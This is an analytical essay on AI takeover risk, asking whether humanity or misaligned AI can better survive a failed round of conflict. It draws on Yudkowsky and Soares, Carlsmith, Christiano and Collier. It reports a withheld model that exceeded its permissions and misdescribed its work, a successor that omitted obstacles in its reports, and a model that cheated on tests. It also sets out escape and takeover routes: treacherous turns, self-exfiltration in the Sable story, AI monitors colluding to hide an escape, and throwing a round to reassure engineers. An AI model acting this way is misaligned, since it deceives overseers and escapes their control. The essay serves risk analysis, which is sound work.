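# Which side can survive losing a round in a contest between AI and humanity

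## What counts as a round, and what each side can lose in it

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Many researchers worry that such a system, once capable enough, could try to gain power or escape human control, and that people might fail to stop it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that some specialists find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

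People who take the danger seriously also disagree about how much each side would have left after losing a round. One real case and one imagined case show why.

In late September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company confirmed that the model fell short on safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) cites an OpenAI statement that the model had problems with "staying within scope and authorization" and with how it described its own work to the user. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the model tried to use a tool or service without proper permission during one task, and that tests found it more prone to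 mislead people about what it had and had not done. OpenAI released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than two months after withholding GPT-6.1.

In the imagined case where humanity loses a round, AI systems come to direct the money, infrastructure and weapons that people depend on, and no group of people can overrule them any longer. If this lasts, there is no second humanity that could learn from the loss and try again.

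The two cases differ in kind as well as in outcome. OpenAI complained that GPT-6.1 Astra overreached while doing assigned work, which is very different from a bid for power. The episode shows how a developer replaces a model, but it is weak evidence about how a real contest would go.

### Rounds, warning shots and responses

A round is one attempt by AI systems to gain power or escape human direction, together with the human response. The definition includes the response because what each side loses depends partly on it. For example, an AI might copy itself to an outside server, and an engineer might delete the copy an hour later. The AI side loses very little if the developer then changes nothing, but a great deal if every developer changes how it trains its models.

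A round is therefore different from a "loss of control", the more common term in the literature. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a paper on autonomous AI agents, defines that term in a narrow and testable way. An operator has lost control of an agent when, at some step, the agent executes an action outside the set the operator has authorised, the action changes something observable in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Intentions do not count, and neither do attempts that a safeguard blocks. A blocked escape is still a round, however, and the AI side has lost it.

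People can also lose control of AI without any round taking place. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists malfunctions that involve no misaligned aim among the possible triggers. Bengio and colleagues distinguish "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that their own influence fades. This passive loss could still end badly for people, but it is not a contest because nobody attempts anything, so arguments about who survives a failed attempt do not apply to it.

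Takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, rather than people, control humanity's future. An AI, or a group of AIs, has a decisive strategic advantage when it could take over if it tried. It might hold this advantage for months without using it, and people might not notice. Some writers call people's first encounter with an AI that has this advantage the "first critical try", because people can correct mistakes made in earlier encounters but may not be able to correct mistakes made in this one. An AI can also misjudge its position and try to take over without the advantage, in which case it will probably fail.

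A failure of that kind can serve as a warning shot, which is a visible failure or failed attempt that reveals a danger while people can still act on it. This excludes attempts that the developer never detects and those revealed only after a takeover. An event can count as a warning shot even if nobody changes course in response. A stricter definition would include only events that convince most sceptics, but then we couldn't ask whether people ignore warning shots, because an ignored one would not qualify.

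A decisive response is a human reaction that removes the threat from a whole lineage of models or from all developers, not just from the model that was caught. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was not decisive, because it kept one model from the public but left the company free to train the next. Bengio and colleagues name three preconditions for loss of control, each of which a response can target: an AI needs sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. Withholding a model removes the opportunity, retraining aims to change the propensity, and halting the training of stronger models would limit capabilities. If all developers took part, a halt would reach well beyond any model that had misbehaved.

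### What the AI side can lose

"The AI" can refer to several things, some much more durable than others. A trained AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, which a developer can load onto many machines at once. Each running copy is an instance of the model. A lineage is the series of models that one developer trains by similar methods, and a successor is the next model in it, trained after an earlier one was withdrawn or superseded. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, belong to one lineage. "The AI" can also mean all misaligned systems together, whoever built them.

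A model loses almost nothing when one of its instances is shut down, because the file remains and other copies keep running. It loses more when it is withdrawn, but much of it can survive in later models. Origo reported that OpenAI may use the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training, which could produce later models. A successor built that way would start with much of what the withdrawn model had learned, along with any corrections the developer had managed to add.

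It is harder to say whether the aims survive along with the skills. Developers shape a model's aims through training, and Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. The developer may reward an imperfect stand-in for what it wants, or the model may draw the wrong general lesson from its training data. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A second agent trained on the same levels would probably learn the same mistake, which is the reason to think of a lineage as a unit. A developer that changes the training, however, may get a different result.

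OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), states that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. However, it was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. That comparison leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, so it cannot show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better or worse than the withheld model it replaced. The omissions resemble one of the two faults that OpenAI gave as its reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

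What counts as a loss also depends on what the AI wants. If an instance cares only about its own continued running, deletion is a total loss, even if its successor thrives. If a model wants some state of the world and its successor wants the same, replacement only delays the pursuit of that aim. If the successor wants something else, the old model has lost completely, even though its developer still has a misaligned AI. To humans, the last two cases look much alike, because a threat persists in both. The phrase "the AI side" hides this difference. It can also suggest that AIs are a team when they may not be, since misaligned systems from different developers could have aims that conflict with one another as much as with ours.

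### What humanity can lose

Human losses vary just as widely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that people can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. A company that cannot stop an AI agent from altering its servers has lost control of them, but its country's courts, power grid and elected government may still be working as before.

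That is a security incident, the least severe level, and the one to which the definition in *The Missing Boundary* applies. The second level is a disaster with survivors, in which AI systems do great damage but people keep the institutions they need to respond. The third is a recoverable loss of control, in which AI systems hold power that no human body can override for the time being, but people still have some way to regain control. The fourth is permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, with no prospect of directing their own future again, and the fifth is extinction.

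Stix and colleagues at the research organisation Apollo Research built a coarser scale by plotting 12 scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how difficult the harm is to interrupt once it is under way). They used economic impact as a proxy for both and drew three categories from the graph. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. "Bounded loss of control" covers great damage that people can contain, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict loss of control" covers permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as extinction. They warn that the boundaries between the categories are not exact.

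In a contest of repeated rounds, how long a loss lasts matters more than how severe it is. A disaster that kills many people can leave the survivors in charge and better prepared, while a takeover that kills no one could be permanent. Stix and colleagues put human disempowerment outside their scope because of its uncertain nature. That is understandable for a guide to emergency planning, but it leaves out an outcome that is central to much of the present disagreement.

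Existing definitions of loss of control do not settle where the point of no return lies. Stix and colleagues found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible, whereas several other documents describe it as leaving no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues covers cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". These are different levels of loss, because a people that regains control, even after terrible losses, can fight another round.

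An irreversible loss is one after which humanity cannot regain control of its future. It covers permanent disempowerment and extinction. A takeover is not necessarily an irreversible loss, because it might in principle be undone. Chin and colleagues argue that people can also lose control through AI disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. If a civilisation collapsed for good in this way, its loss would be irreversible even though there was no victor. People living through a takeover might be unable to tell whether it was permanent, since the early stages could look the same either way.

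The table ranks each side's losses in parallel columns, from lightest at the top to heaviest at the bottom. Losses in the same row are not equally severe, so a withdrawn model is not equivalent to a disaster with survivors.

| Loss on the AI side | What could try again | Loss on the human side | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instance | Other copies of the same model | A security incident | Repair the damage and change the safeguards |
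| A model | Its successors, possibly with similar aims | A disaster with survivors | Contain the harm and act against its cause |
| A lineage | Misaligned models from other developers | Control that people can regain | Win it back, perhaps at great cost |
| All misaligned systems | Nothing, until someone trains another | Permanent disempowerment | Live on without control of their future |
| No further rung | | Extinction | Nothing |

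Unlike human extinction, even one of the AI side's most severe losses, the defeat of every misaligned system, could be undone, because the knowledge of how to build a new one would remain.

### Two simple claims

Much of the argument over which side is more fragile comes down to the claims that humanity can lose only once and that an AI is finished if it fails once.

Humanity can suffer an irreversible loss only once, almost by definition, but it can plainly lose to an AI in more than one security incident. The claim that humanity can lose only once matters if a single round could take people from ordinary life to permanent disempowerment, or if smaller losses could weaken them until an AI could win such a round. The claim does not establish how likely either is.

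A failed attempt may well finish the AI instance that someone deletes, or the model that its developer withdraws and never uses again. It finishes the lineage only if people respond decisively. Anyone who claims that a failed attempt would finish the lineage is therefore predicting that the attempt would be visible enough to prompt such a response, and that people would follow through.

If both claims are true, the first serious round would settle the contest for good, whoever won. If both are false, people and misaligned AI systems might each win and lose rounds for a long time. People are in the worst position if their own losses are final and the AI side's are not, because they would then have to win every round, while the AI side would need to win only one.

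Which of these situations is real depends on several things. One is how the risk adds up over repeated attempts, which depends on whether an AI would strike early or wait for a stronger position. Another is whether retraining or replacing a caught model removes the misaligned aim or only the behaviour that exposed it. A third is whether people could regain control once AI systems held it, and by what means. Finally, a failed attempt ends an AI's chances only if people act on the warning beyond the one model they caught. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had trained its next model to respect safety restrictions more reliably, but this measure covers only one successor at one developer.

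## The case that humanity cannot afford a single loss

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that humanity is by far the more fragile side. Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms every human at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. Much of the book is about how hard it is to give an AI the aims its developers intend. Their view also depends on the claim that people cannot test such a system under the conditions that matter, because a failure there would leave nobody to learn from it.

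In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an earlier list of the dangers, Yudkowsky wrote that he was not claiming any of the difficulties would be impossible to overcome if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects them to have neither.

### From correctable systems to the first critical try

Proponents and critics of this argument agree that people can correct weak AI systems. If a coding agent deletes the wrong files, its developer can see the damage, retrain the model and release it again. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use "Before" for the period when AI systems can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change their aims. "After" begins once an AI, or a group of AIs, could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers have to do all their learning Before, and what they learn has to work After.

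The next step in the argument is that a system able to win need not give any warning beforehand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in *Superintelligence* (2014) with a story about a misleading trend. Over several decades, driverless cars crash less often as their software improves, and military robots kill fewer bystanders. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. A group of researchers then tests a much more general system in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. The system becomes more cooperative as its intelligence grows, so they let it out, and it turns on them.

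Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. The researchers in his story correctly identified a trend in their data, but it held only while the AI was too weak to win.

The simplest reason for an AI with long-range aims to wait before acting on them is that developers retrain or shut down systems that misbehave. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a smarter-than-human AI to hide its plans until people can no longer respond, for instance because it already has code running elsewhere on the internet. To do this, the AI has to care about what happens later, understand that people are watching it, and conceal its aims well enough to pass their tests.

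Bostrom describes two other routes to a treacherous turn, neither of which requires the AI to want to survive. In one, the AI may not mind being shut down because it expects its programmers to replace it with a system that has similar aims. It might even lose a round on purpose, malfunctioning in a way that reassures the engineers who examine it afterwards, so that they trust its successor more.

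The other route involves no deception at first. Suppose an AI aims to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by giving good answers and earning the sponsor money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing in the early tests, because the AI had not yet thought of the plan.

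If an AI's behaviour depends on whether it could win, the only complete test is one in which it really could win, and people cannot repeat that test if it goes badly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this first critical try to choosing a dictator. You might make your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power, but the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job. Even if he behaves well, you learn little about what he would do with an army.

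An obvious remedy is to trick a weaker AI into believing it could take over, watch what it does, and train it not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system that falls for the trick is less capable than the one they worry about. They also think that being told about a weapon is very different from building one and understanding it in detail. Developers could instead try to read the AI's internal states and predict what it would do if it really could take over. But that prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds work that nobody could have tested in that situation. If the AI had built smarter successors by then, the theory would also have to cover minds that no one had studied.

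Proponents of this argument illustrate the danger with a story about physics. Aliens offer Earth great wealth if it can deliver a package to a distant star, and destruction if it fails. Scientists have just discovered Newtonian mechanics, which has passed every test they can think of. The theory would still fail near the speed of light, but almost the only hints of this are small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. A regulator would have to forbid the launch because of those anomalies, despite the theory's many successful predictions.

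The story shows that a theory with an excellent record can fail in a new setting, but not how often this happens. In the discussion below *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a post by Boaz Barak of OpenAI, one sceptic made the opposite point that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a reason to think that the move from Before to After is more like the interstellar delivery. Their reason is that a machine does not know it has arrived in Australia and has nothing to gain by behaving differently there, whereas a misaligned AI might recognise a real chance to take over and have a strong incentive to use it.

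How much current tests depend on the weakness of current models is debatable. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, which reviews how Yudkowsky's list has held up, concluded from documents published by the AI developer Anthropic that its checks for misalignment rely heavily on its models lacking the skill to hide it. The commenter added that the company's own reports give less assurance as the models improve. This is one reader's judgement, but it describes how the start of the gap would look from inside a developer, with tests still finding no misalignment but giving less assurance that there is none.

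### Why engineers could learn from Apollo 1

Engineers have often learned from disasters, even deadly ones. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Will there be warning shots?*, but they use Apollo 1 to explain why they expect AI developers to do worse.

On 27 January 1967, fire broke out in the Apollo 1 cabin during a launch simulation and killed all three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component, and they traced the fire to a probable cause, a silver-plated copper wire near a leaky coolant line. A door had worn away the wire's insulation. They also worked out why the fire was so deadly. The cabin contained pure oxygen and flammable materials, and the crew could not open the hatch without first venting the cabin, using controls that were behind the fire. NASA later landed astronauts on the Moon in six of seven attempts.

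Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when a model misbehaves, AI developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after high-profile cases that Yudkowsky and Soares link to psychosis and suicide. They don't blame laziness alone, because training adjusts billions of numbers and no one can tell from those numbers why the model flatters people. They compare developers to alchemists who saw their colleagues go mad but did not know that mercury was the poison.

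Knowing what caused a failure tells you where else to look. An engineer who suspects that a worn wire caused a fire can check the other wires and predict which design changes would make another fire more likely. But a developer who knows only that a behaviour has become rarer in tests can't predict what would bring it back. If the AI had held back only because it was weak, gaining real power would be one of the conditions most likely to bring the behaviour back.

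The contrast is slightly overstated. NASA's engineers found only a probable cause of the fire, but that was enough to build a safer spacecraft, so AI developers might also manage with partial understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the Apollo programme was already close to working. They think failure mainly teaches people whose plans are nearly right, and they do not think AI developers are anywhere near that point. A simpler difference is that NASA could recover from the fire, which killed three people but left the agency intact to investigate it.

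### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the link between the first critical try and decisive strategic advantage. People are safe from a takeover, whatever the AIs' motives, until AIs have that advantage, after which their safety depends entirely on those motives.

Carlsmith admits the line may be blurred. Any real attempt has some chance of success, so there may be a series of AIs, each more likely to win than the last.

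He distinguishes four kinds of advantage by how many AIs would have to act and how closely together. For this purpose, he counts copies of a model as one agent if they are working towards the same outcome in the world, and he includes later versions and AI-trained successors that keep the same goals. Systems from different developers count as separate agents even when their goals are similar.

An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), by the journalist Jakub Kraus, summarises a story of this sort from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. An AI named Sable gets around its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, and runs that copy where nobody is monitoring it. It then gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, and improves itself until no one can stop it. Sable may run on many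 machines, but by Carlsmith's way of counting, it is one agent.

He thinks people have the best chance of avoiding this kind. They would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single AI, by spreading power widely, including the power that comes from AI, and by continually improving their defences. This would be much harder if one system could copy or improve itself very quickly, or began with a large lead. Kraus makes the related point that Sable's success depends on a series of lapses that people could correct. Better security might stop the theft, and stricter laboratory controls might stop the pandemic.

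A group of AIs has a coordination advantage if they could take over by working together and are able to work together. For example, a company might use one powerful AI for research, a second to check the first one's work, and a third to defend its network. If the research AI tries to escape alone, the others catch it. But if all three cooperate, the checker reports nothing unusual, the network defender opens a way out, and the company's staff don't notice the escape.

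This advantage is harder to avoid because the best protection against one powerful AI may be other powerful AIs. Carlsmith suggests relying less on AI agents for that protection and more on people, software that does not pursue its own goals, and tools whose properties people can verify. Another approach is to deny the AIs private channels for planning. Carlsmith thinks this could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but doubts it would hold against highly superintelligent ones. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic about having superintelligences police one another, and point out that people would get only one chance to see whether the arrangement worked.

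A short-term correlation advantage requires no agreement among the AIs. They could disempower humanity if enough of them sought power within a short period. For example, Carlsmith suggests that a war or natural disaster could make a grab for power more promising for many AIs at once. One AI's open rebellion could have the same effect, because others might want to join the winning side or fear that its defeat would weaken their own position.

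The timing of escapes matters. Suppose response teams can deal with three escaped AI systems at once, and each case takes a month. Twelve escapes spread evenly over a year would cause them little trouble. If the same twelve happened in one week during a war, nine would be free to copy themselves and gather resources while the teams worked on the first three. Cutting off communication between the AIs would not help, because they would not need to communicate to escape at the same time. Carlsmith thinks it may be hard to prevent AIs from ever gaining this kind of advantage. The most promising precaution may be to make sure that a crisis does not weaken human defences everywhere at once.

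A long-term correlation advantage is similar, but the attempts are spread over a long period. In Carlsmith's example, one AI escapes from its developer and spreads through server farms in one country, and some time later an unrelated AI does the same in another. This kind is easier to avoid than the short-term one, because if six months pass between the escapes, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins. If it did exist, though, it would be more dangerous, since the attempts would not have to come close together. Suppose each case in the earlier calculation took six months instead of one. The teams could then finish only six cases a year, so with twelve escapes a year, the number of AIs at large would grow by six a year, although no single week would look like an emergency.

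People can survive an advantage of any of these kinds if the AIs that hold it do not use it. With a unilateral advantage, whether it is used depends on the aims of one system. A group may be safer, because one member that refuses to join can spoil the plan if the others need its help. This protection would be weak if the members all had similar training and had picked up the same misaligned aim.

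Some groups of people already have something like a coordination advantage over others. A country's soldiers, for example, could probably overthrow its government if they all agreed to. Carlsmith asks how much our comfort with this depends on trusting people's values, and how much on other things that restrain them. If it depends mostly on these other restraints, we need to know whether they would also restrain AIs.

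### How much the argument establishes

A failure can be unlikely even if people could not learn from it. Carlsmith gives the example of drinking from a new bottle of water. If the water were poisoned, you could not learn from your mistake, but you drink it because bottled water is almost never poisoned. The argument about the first critical try therefore needs a separate reason to expect that AIs will be misaligned at that point. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the difficulty of shaping an AI's aims is such a reason. Someone who thinks ordinary training rarely produces AIs that hide their aims could accept everything they say about testing and still expect the first critical try to go well.

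The required standard may also be lower than it first appears. Carlsmith later called the problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), meaning that good behaviour has to carry over to new and dangerous situations without a single catastrophic error. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he adds that an AI's motives have to be safe only in the situations it actually encounters that give it a chance to go rogue, not in every situation a philosopher could invent. That standard is still demanding because the AI has to meet it the first time.

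Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he complains that Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot. For example, researchers can study in advance how an AI might act more aligned than it is in order to deceive its developers. If they solve that problem, they can then study whatever the deception was hiding. The Moon landings also offer some support for the optimists, because they show that people can sometimes prepare for an attempt they have never made by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough.

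This narrows the dispute, but the danger remains. Christiano warns that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so their failures may not force them to solve it in time. He concludes that having to succeed on the first critical try makes the problem far harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science.

Kraus argues that Yudkowsky and Soares do not clearly explain why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AIs that could take over. If capabilities rise gradually, each generation might resemble the last closely enough for the same safety methods to keep working with small changes.

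An AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its capabilities grow gradually. A participant in the discussion under Barak's post imagined an AI whose estimated chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and which acts only once that chance reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 23 per cent, the AI behaves well for 22 days and tries to take over on the 23rd. The example depends on the AI hiding its aims for all 22 days, and Kraus could fairly reply that developers might find other evidence of those aims before the threshold.

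Critics also object to the name "first critical try." Today's AI systems are already fairly general but still far too weak to disempower humanity. By the time someone builds one that could, developers will have tried to align many earlier systems, so these critics would call the event a last try. They add that humanity would not be making the try unaided, since AI systems would have done much of the research behind it.

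The objection rightly corrects readers who take "first try" to mean that developers will face the problem with no experience. Developers will have a long record of successes and failures. For people who expect gradual progress to allow many tries, the main question is how much developers can learn from that record. The objection also makes it harder to treat the first general AI as the moment of danger.

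However, the critical system in this argument is the first AI that could win, which need not be the first AI that anyone builds. All earlier experience would come from AIs that could not win. The first try against an AI that could win would be the last only if people failed. If they succeeded, developers would probably go on to build stronger AIs, each with its own advantage.

Another participant in the discussion under Barak's post described this as a repeated game in which you can lose only once. Suppose developers align one superintelligence, and a smarter one follows the next year. They will have had some months to improve their methods, but if those methods fail on the new system, the earlier success will not save anyone.

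## The case that the AI cannot afford a failed attempt

An AI that wants to take over also has reason to fear a single mistake. People own the computers it runs on, control the training that produces its successors, and can withdraw it from use. If it tries to seize power and fails, it shows them what it wants and how it planned to get it.

Suppose a model running inside an AI company finds a flaw in the company's network and tries to copy itself to an outside server, but an engineer notices the traffic and stops the transfer. The company can then fix the flaw, which the model might otherwise have saved for a better moment, and search the records of every other instance for signs of the same plan. Because the instances are copies of one trained model, what one did is good evidence of what the others would do in the same position. The company therefore learns much more about the other instances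 than police learn about a gang by arresting one member.

Investigators could also experiment on the model. Psychologists' experiments on people are slow and expensive, and ethics and law rightly limit what they may try. Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that developers are much freer. If a model does something alarming, such as blackmailing someone, they can test it in a vast number of variations on that situation to find what triggers the behaviour. They can then repeat the tests after each change to its training.

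An AI that expected a failed attempt to be its last, and cared whether its aims survived, would want to be nearly sure of success before it tried anything. Its developers would have more room for error, because they could lose many small rounds to weaker systems, repairing the damage and improving their defences each time. The first AI capable of winning would then face people who had practised on its predecessors. This is the iteration argument, and people have made many other technologies safer in this way.

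However, if a failed attempt does an AI so much harm, a capable AI will avoid failing where people can see it, and developers will have less to learn from. The argument therefore holds only if some AIs are clumsy enough to expose themselves, yet similar enough to later AIs that developers can learn from their failures.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that we should expect early evidence of what AIs can do, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things and this works against any system that hides its abilities. Before anyone has an AI that can develop molecular nanotechnology, they will have had one that did something slightly less impressive. This makes it hard for an AI to hide its abilities for long, but it could show all of them and still hide its aims.

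### Collier on gradual progress

Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of their book in Asterisk magazine, argues that their case depends on how AI progresses. She thinks it assumes that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence for anyone to learn much by studying them. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she expects people to have more than one shot.

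Collier finds some support in the record so far. Yudkowsky once predicted that AIs would pass almost immediately from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but they have spent plenty of time in between. Developers have also corrected some alarming behaviour. Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, sent a journalist jealous, angry messages after failing to break up his marriage. By the time of Collier's review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and such open hostility was extremely rare.

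Collier does not expect the methods that controlled early chatbots to work on much more capable systems, and she does not claim that gradual progress will certainly save us. She wrote in the online discussion following her review that she would agree with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone might die. She objects to Yudkowsky and Soares claiming near certainty.

Collier's best argument from the discussion is that whether an AI can take over the world depends on the world as well as on the AI, so she doubts that there is some level of intelligence at which any system could do it. Many takeover stories, for instance, rely on an AI engineering biological weapons. The biologists she consulted doubted that an AI could do this without many rounds of real-world experiments, which would take a long time to set up. She therefore expects a wide range of AIs that outperform human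 experts but could not take over alone. The outcome in that range would depend on how people respond, perhaps with the help of other AIs.

This range matters for the iteration argument because an AI in it could misjudge its chances, try to take over and lose. People would then learn from an opponent much closer to the dangerous kind than any current chatbot. This could happen more often if the range is wider.

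*Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a reply from a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that slow progress would help and that work on weaker systems could improve people's skill at alignment. But it denies that this gives people more than one chance. It compares the situation to a killer asteroid found so late that people have time for only one attempt to deflect it. All the lessons from earlier spacecraft are relevant, but if the attempt fails, everyone still dies. Similarly, beating a weaker AI that tries to take over may teach people something useful, but it gives them no experience with an AI strong enough to win.

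The reply also argues that continuous progress can be fast. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, extends existing trends and still arrives at AIs that improve themselves very quickly.

Collier counts every attempt to align a powerful AI, while the reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, starts counting at the first critical try. The asteroid comparison leaves open how well people could prepare for that try. If engineers had already deflected a hundred smaller asteroids, most of us would feel fairly hopeful about the big one. But an asteroid can't disguise its size until the spacecraft has launched, whereas an AI might hide how dangerous it is until it is too late. *Contra Collier on IABIED* raises a similar worry, that the first dangerous system might also be the first to scheme seriously. It calls this a hard question and does not claim to know the answer.

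Collier pressed the point using the case of Sable, the AI that takes over in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. She asked why lessons from current models would not help to contain Sable if it only does more intensely what those models already do. Another participant answered with an example from the book. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users could still get around the training more easily by asking in Portuguese.

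Collier replied that supervision has also worked well in many cases. She also objected to the book's contrast between "shallow" safeguards and "deep" AI abilities, because she thinks the book uses these adjectives in place of an argument. The Portuguese example shows that a correction can be much narrower than its makers realise, which is a serious problem if the first sign of the gap is a takeover. But in this case ordinary users found the gap and nobody lost control, so developers had a chance to fix it.

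### Passing trust from one generation to the next

If people are unlikely to align a superintelligence at the first attempt, they could try to reach it in smaller steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) proposes that people align an AI about as capable as themselves, which then aligns a slightly more capable successor, and so on, so that no system has to align one vastly smarter than itself. As the AIs do more work that humans cannot check, they also put more work into checking. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* similarly argues that the methods used on GPT-3 do not have to work on GPT-5.4, as long as the methods used on GPT-5.2 do.

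The post describes a very demanding starting point, the "god emperor test". An AI passes if it would keep democratic institutions in power even when it could do whatever it liked. The post says most humans would fail, including a seemingly kind college friend who said he would kill everyone alive and replace them with computing matter designed to feel as much pleasure as possible.

An AI might still pass after ordinary training, because learning to follow instructions in one area often carries over to others. For example, models that learn to follow instructions when answering questions in English also get better at following them in other languages and in programming. If developers had such an AI, they could run the equivalent of 10,000 excellent and trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed and have them work on the remaining problems.

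The chain could also start with a more modest AI. Suppose an AI reliably follows instructions on machine-learning research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, and its developers ask it to build a successor they can trust with 24-month tasks. The older AI would have difficulty judging the successor's work because it could not have done that work itself. The post suggests having many copies of the older AI grade one successor together. The successor could also be tested on hard forecasting questions about past events, when the older AI has the answers and the successor does not. Later generations could take on work outside research, such as leadership and diplomacy.

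The hope is that a mostly obedient AI will build a more obedient one. The post calls this a "basin of instruction following", because systems that start anywhere inside it would move towards better behaviour. This depends on whether errors shrink or grow with each generation. Suppose the first AI ignores its instructions on one task in 100. If each successor does so half as often as the AI that built it, the fifth successor will ignore them on one task in 3,200. If each does so twice as often instead, the fifth will ignore them on almost one task in three.

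Christiano offers an analogy that favours the optimists, in which a programme breeds humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction. He thinks these humans would quite likely stay that way throughout the present range of human ability. If the smartest of them ran the programme carefully, it might break down only at a level far beyond that range. He presents this as a better analogy than natural selection because developers can deliberately shape training, but his conclusion is tentative.

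Critics commenting on the post thought it assumed the hardest part, a trustworthy AI to begin the chain. One pointed out that Claude, Anthropic's model, still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. People can check automatically whether a model has tampered with the tests for its code, but they would find it much harder to check whether a proposed change makes an AI more obedient or only better at evading them. The commenter recalled an early experiment in which human raters judged whether a simulated hand was holding a ball. The hand learned to fool the raters by appearing to grip the ball, which was easier than holding it. An AI doing alignment research could similarly learn to produce convincing arguments that have no substance.

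The post answers that people have to align only the first system in the chain, which need not be much smarter than they are or do much more work than they can evaluate. The post also admits that AIs may already be scheming by the time they can do hard research. It concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments are compatible with a chance of takeover between 10 and 90 per cent.

Current models offer weak evidence about how well corrections carry over from one version to the next. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* recalled that OpenAI's o3 had a reputation for lying, and thought some later models had swung from flattering users to arguing with them coldly. These are one person's impressions, and the commenter considered such failures acceptable at this stage. But if the impressions are accurate, developers are sometimes exchanging one fault for another instead of making the steady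 improvement that the basin requires.

The chain has a further weakness if one of the AIs in it is a schemer. It could train its successors to share its aims, and it would also be the one reporting on whether they were safe. The post replies that an AI would have to disobey instructions on a research task much like the ones it trained on, which should test its character less than suddenly being given command of an army. That is reassuring if the AI has learned to follow instructions for their own sake, but a schemer would see a research task as different from the others if it offered a real chance to take over.

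### Decker's aeroplanes and Alexander's demons

In *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker doubts that alignment needs a special theory or period of research. He was responding to *AI 2040*, a plan for countries to pause AI development at a high level of capability and use the AIs they had to study alignment before going further.

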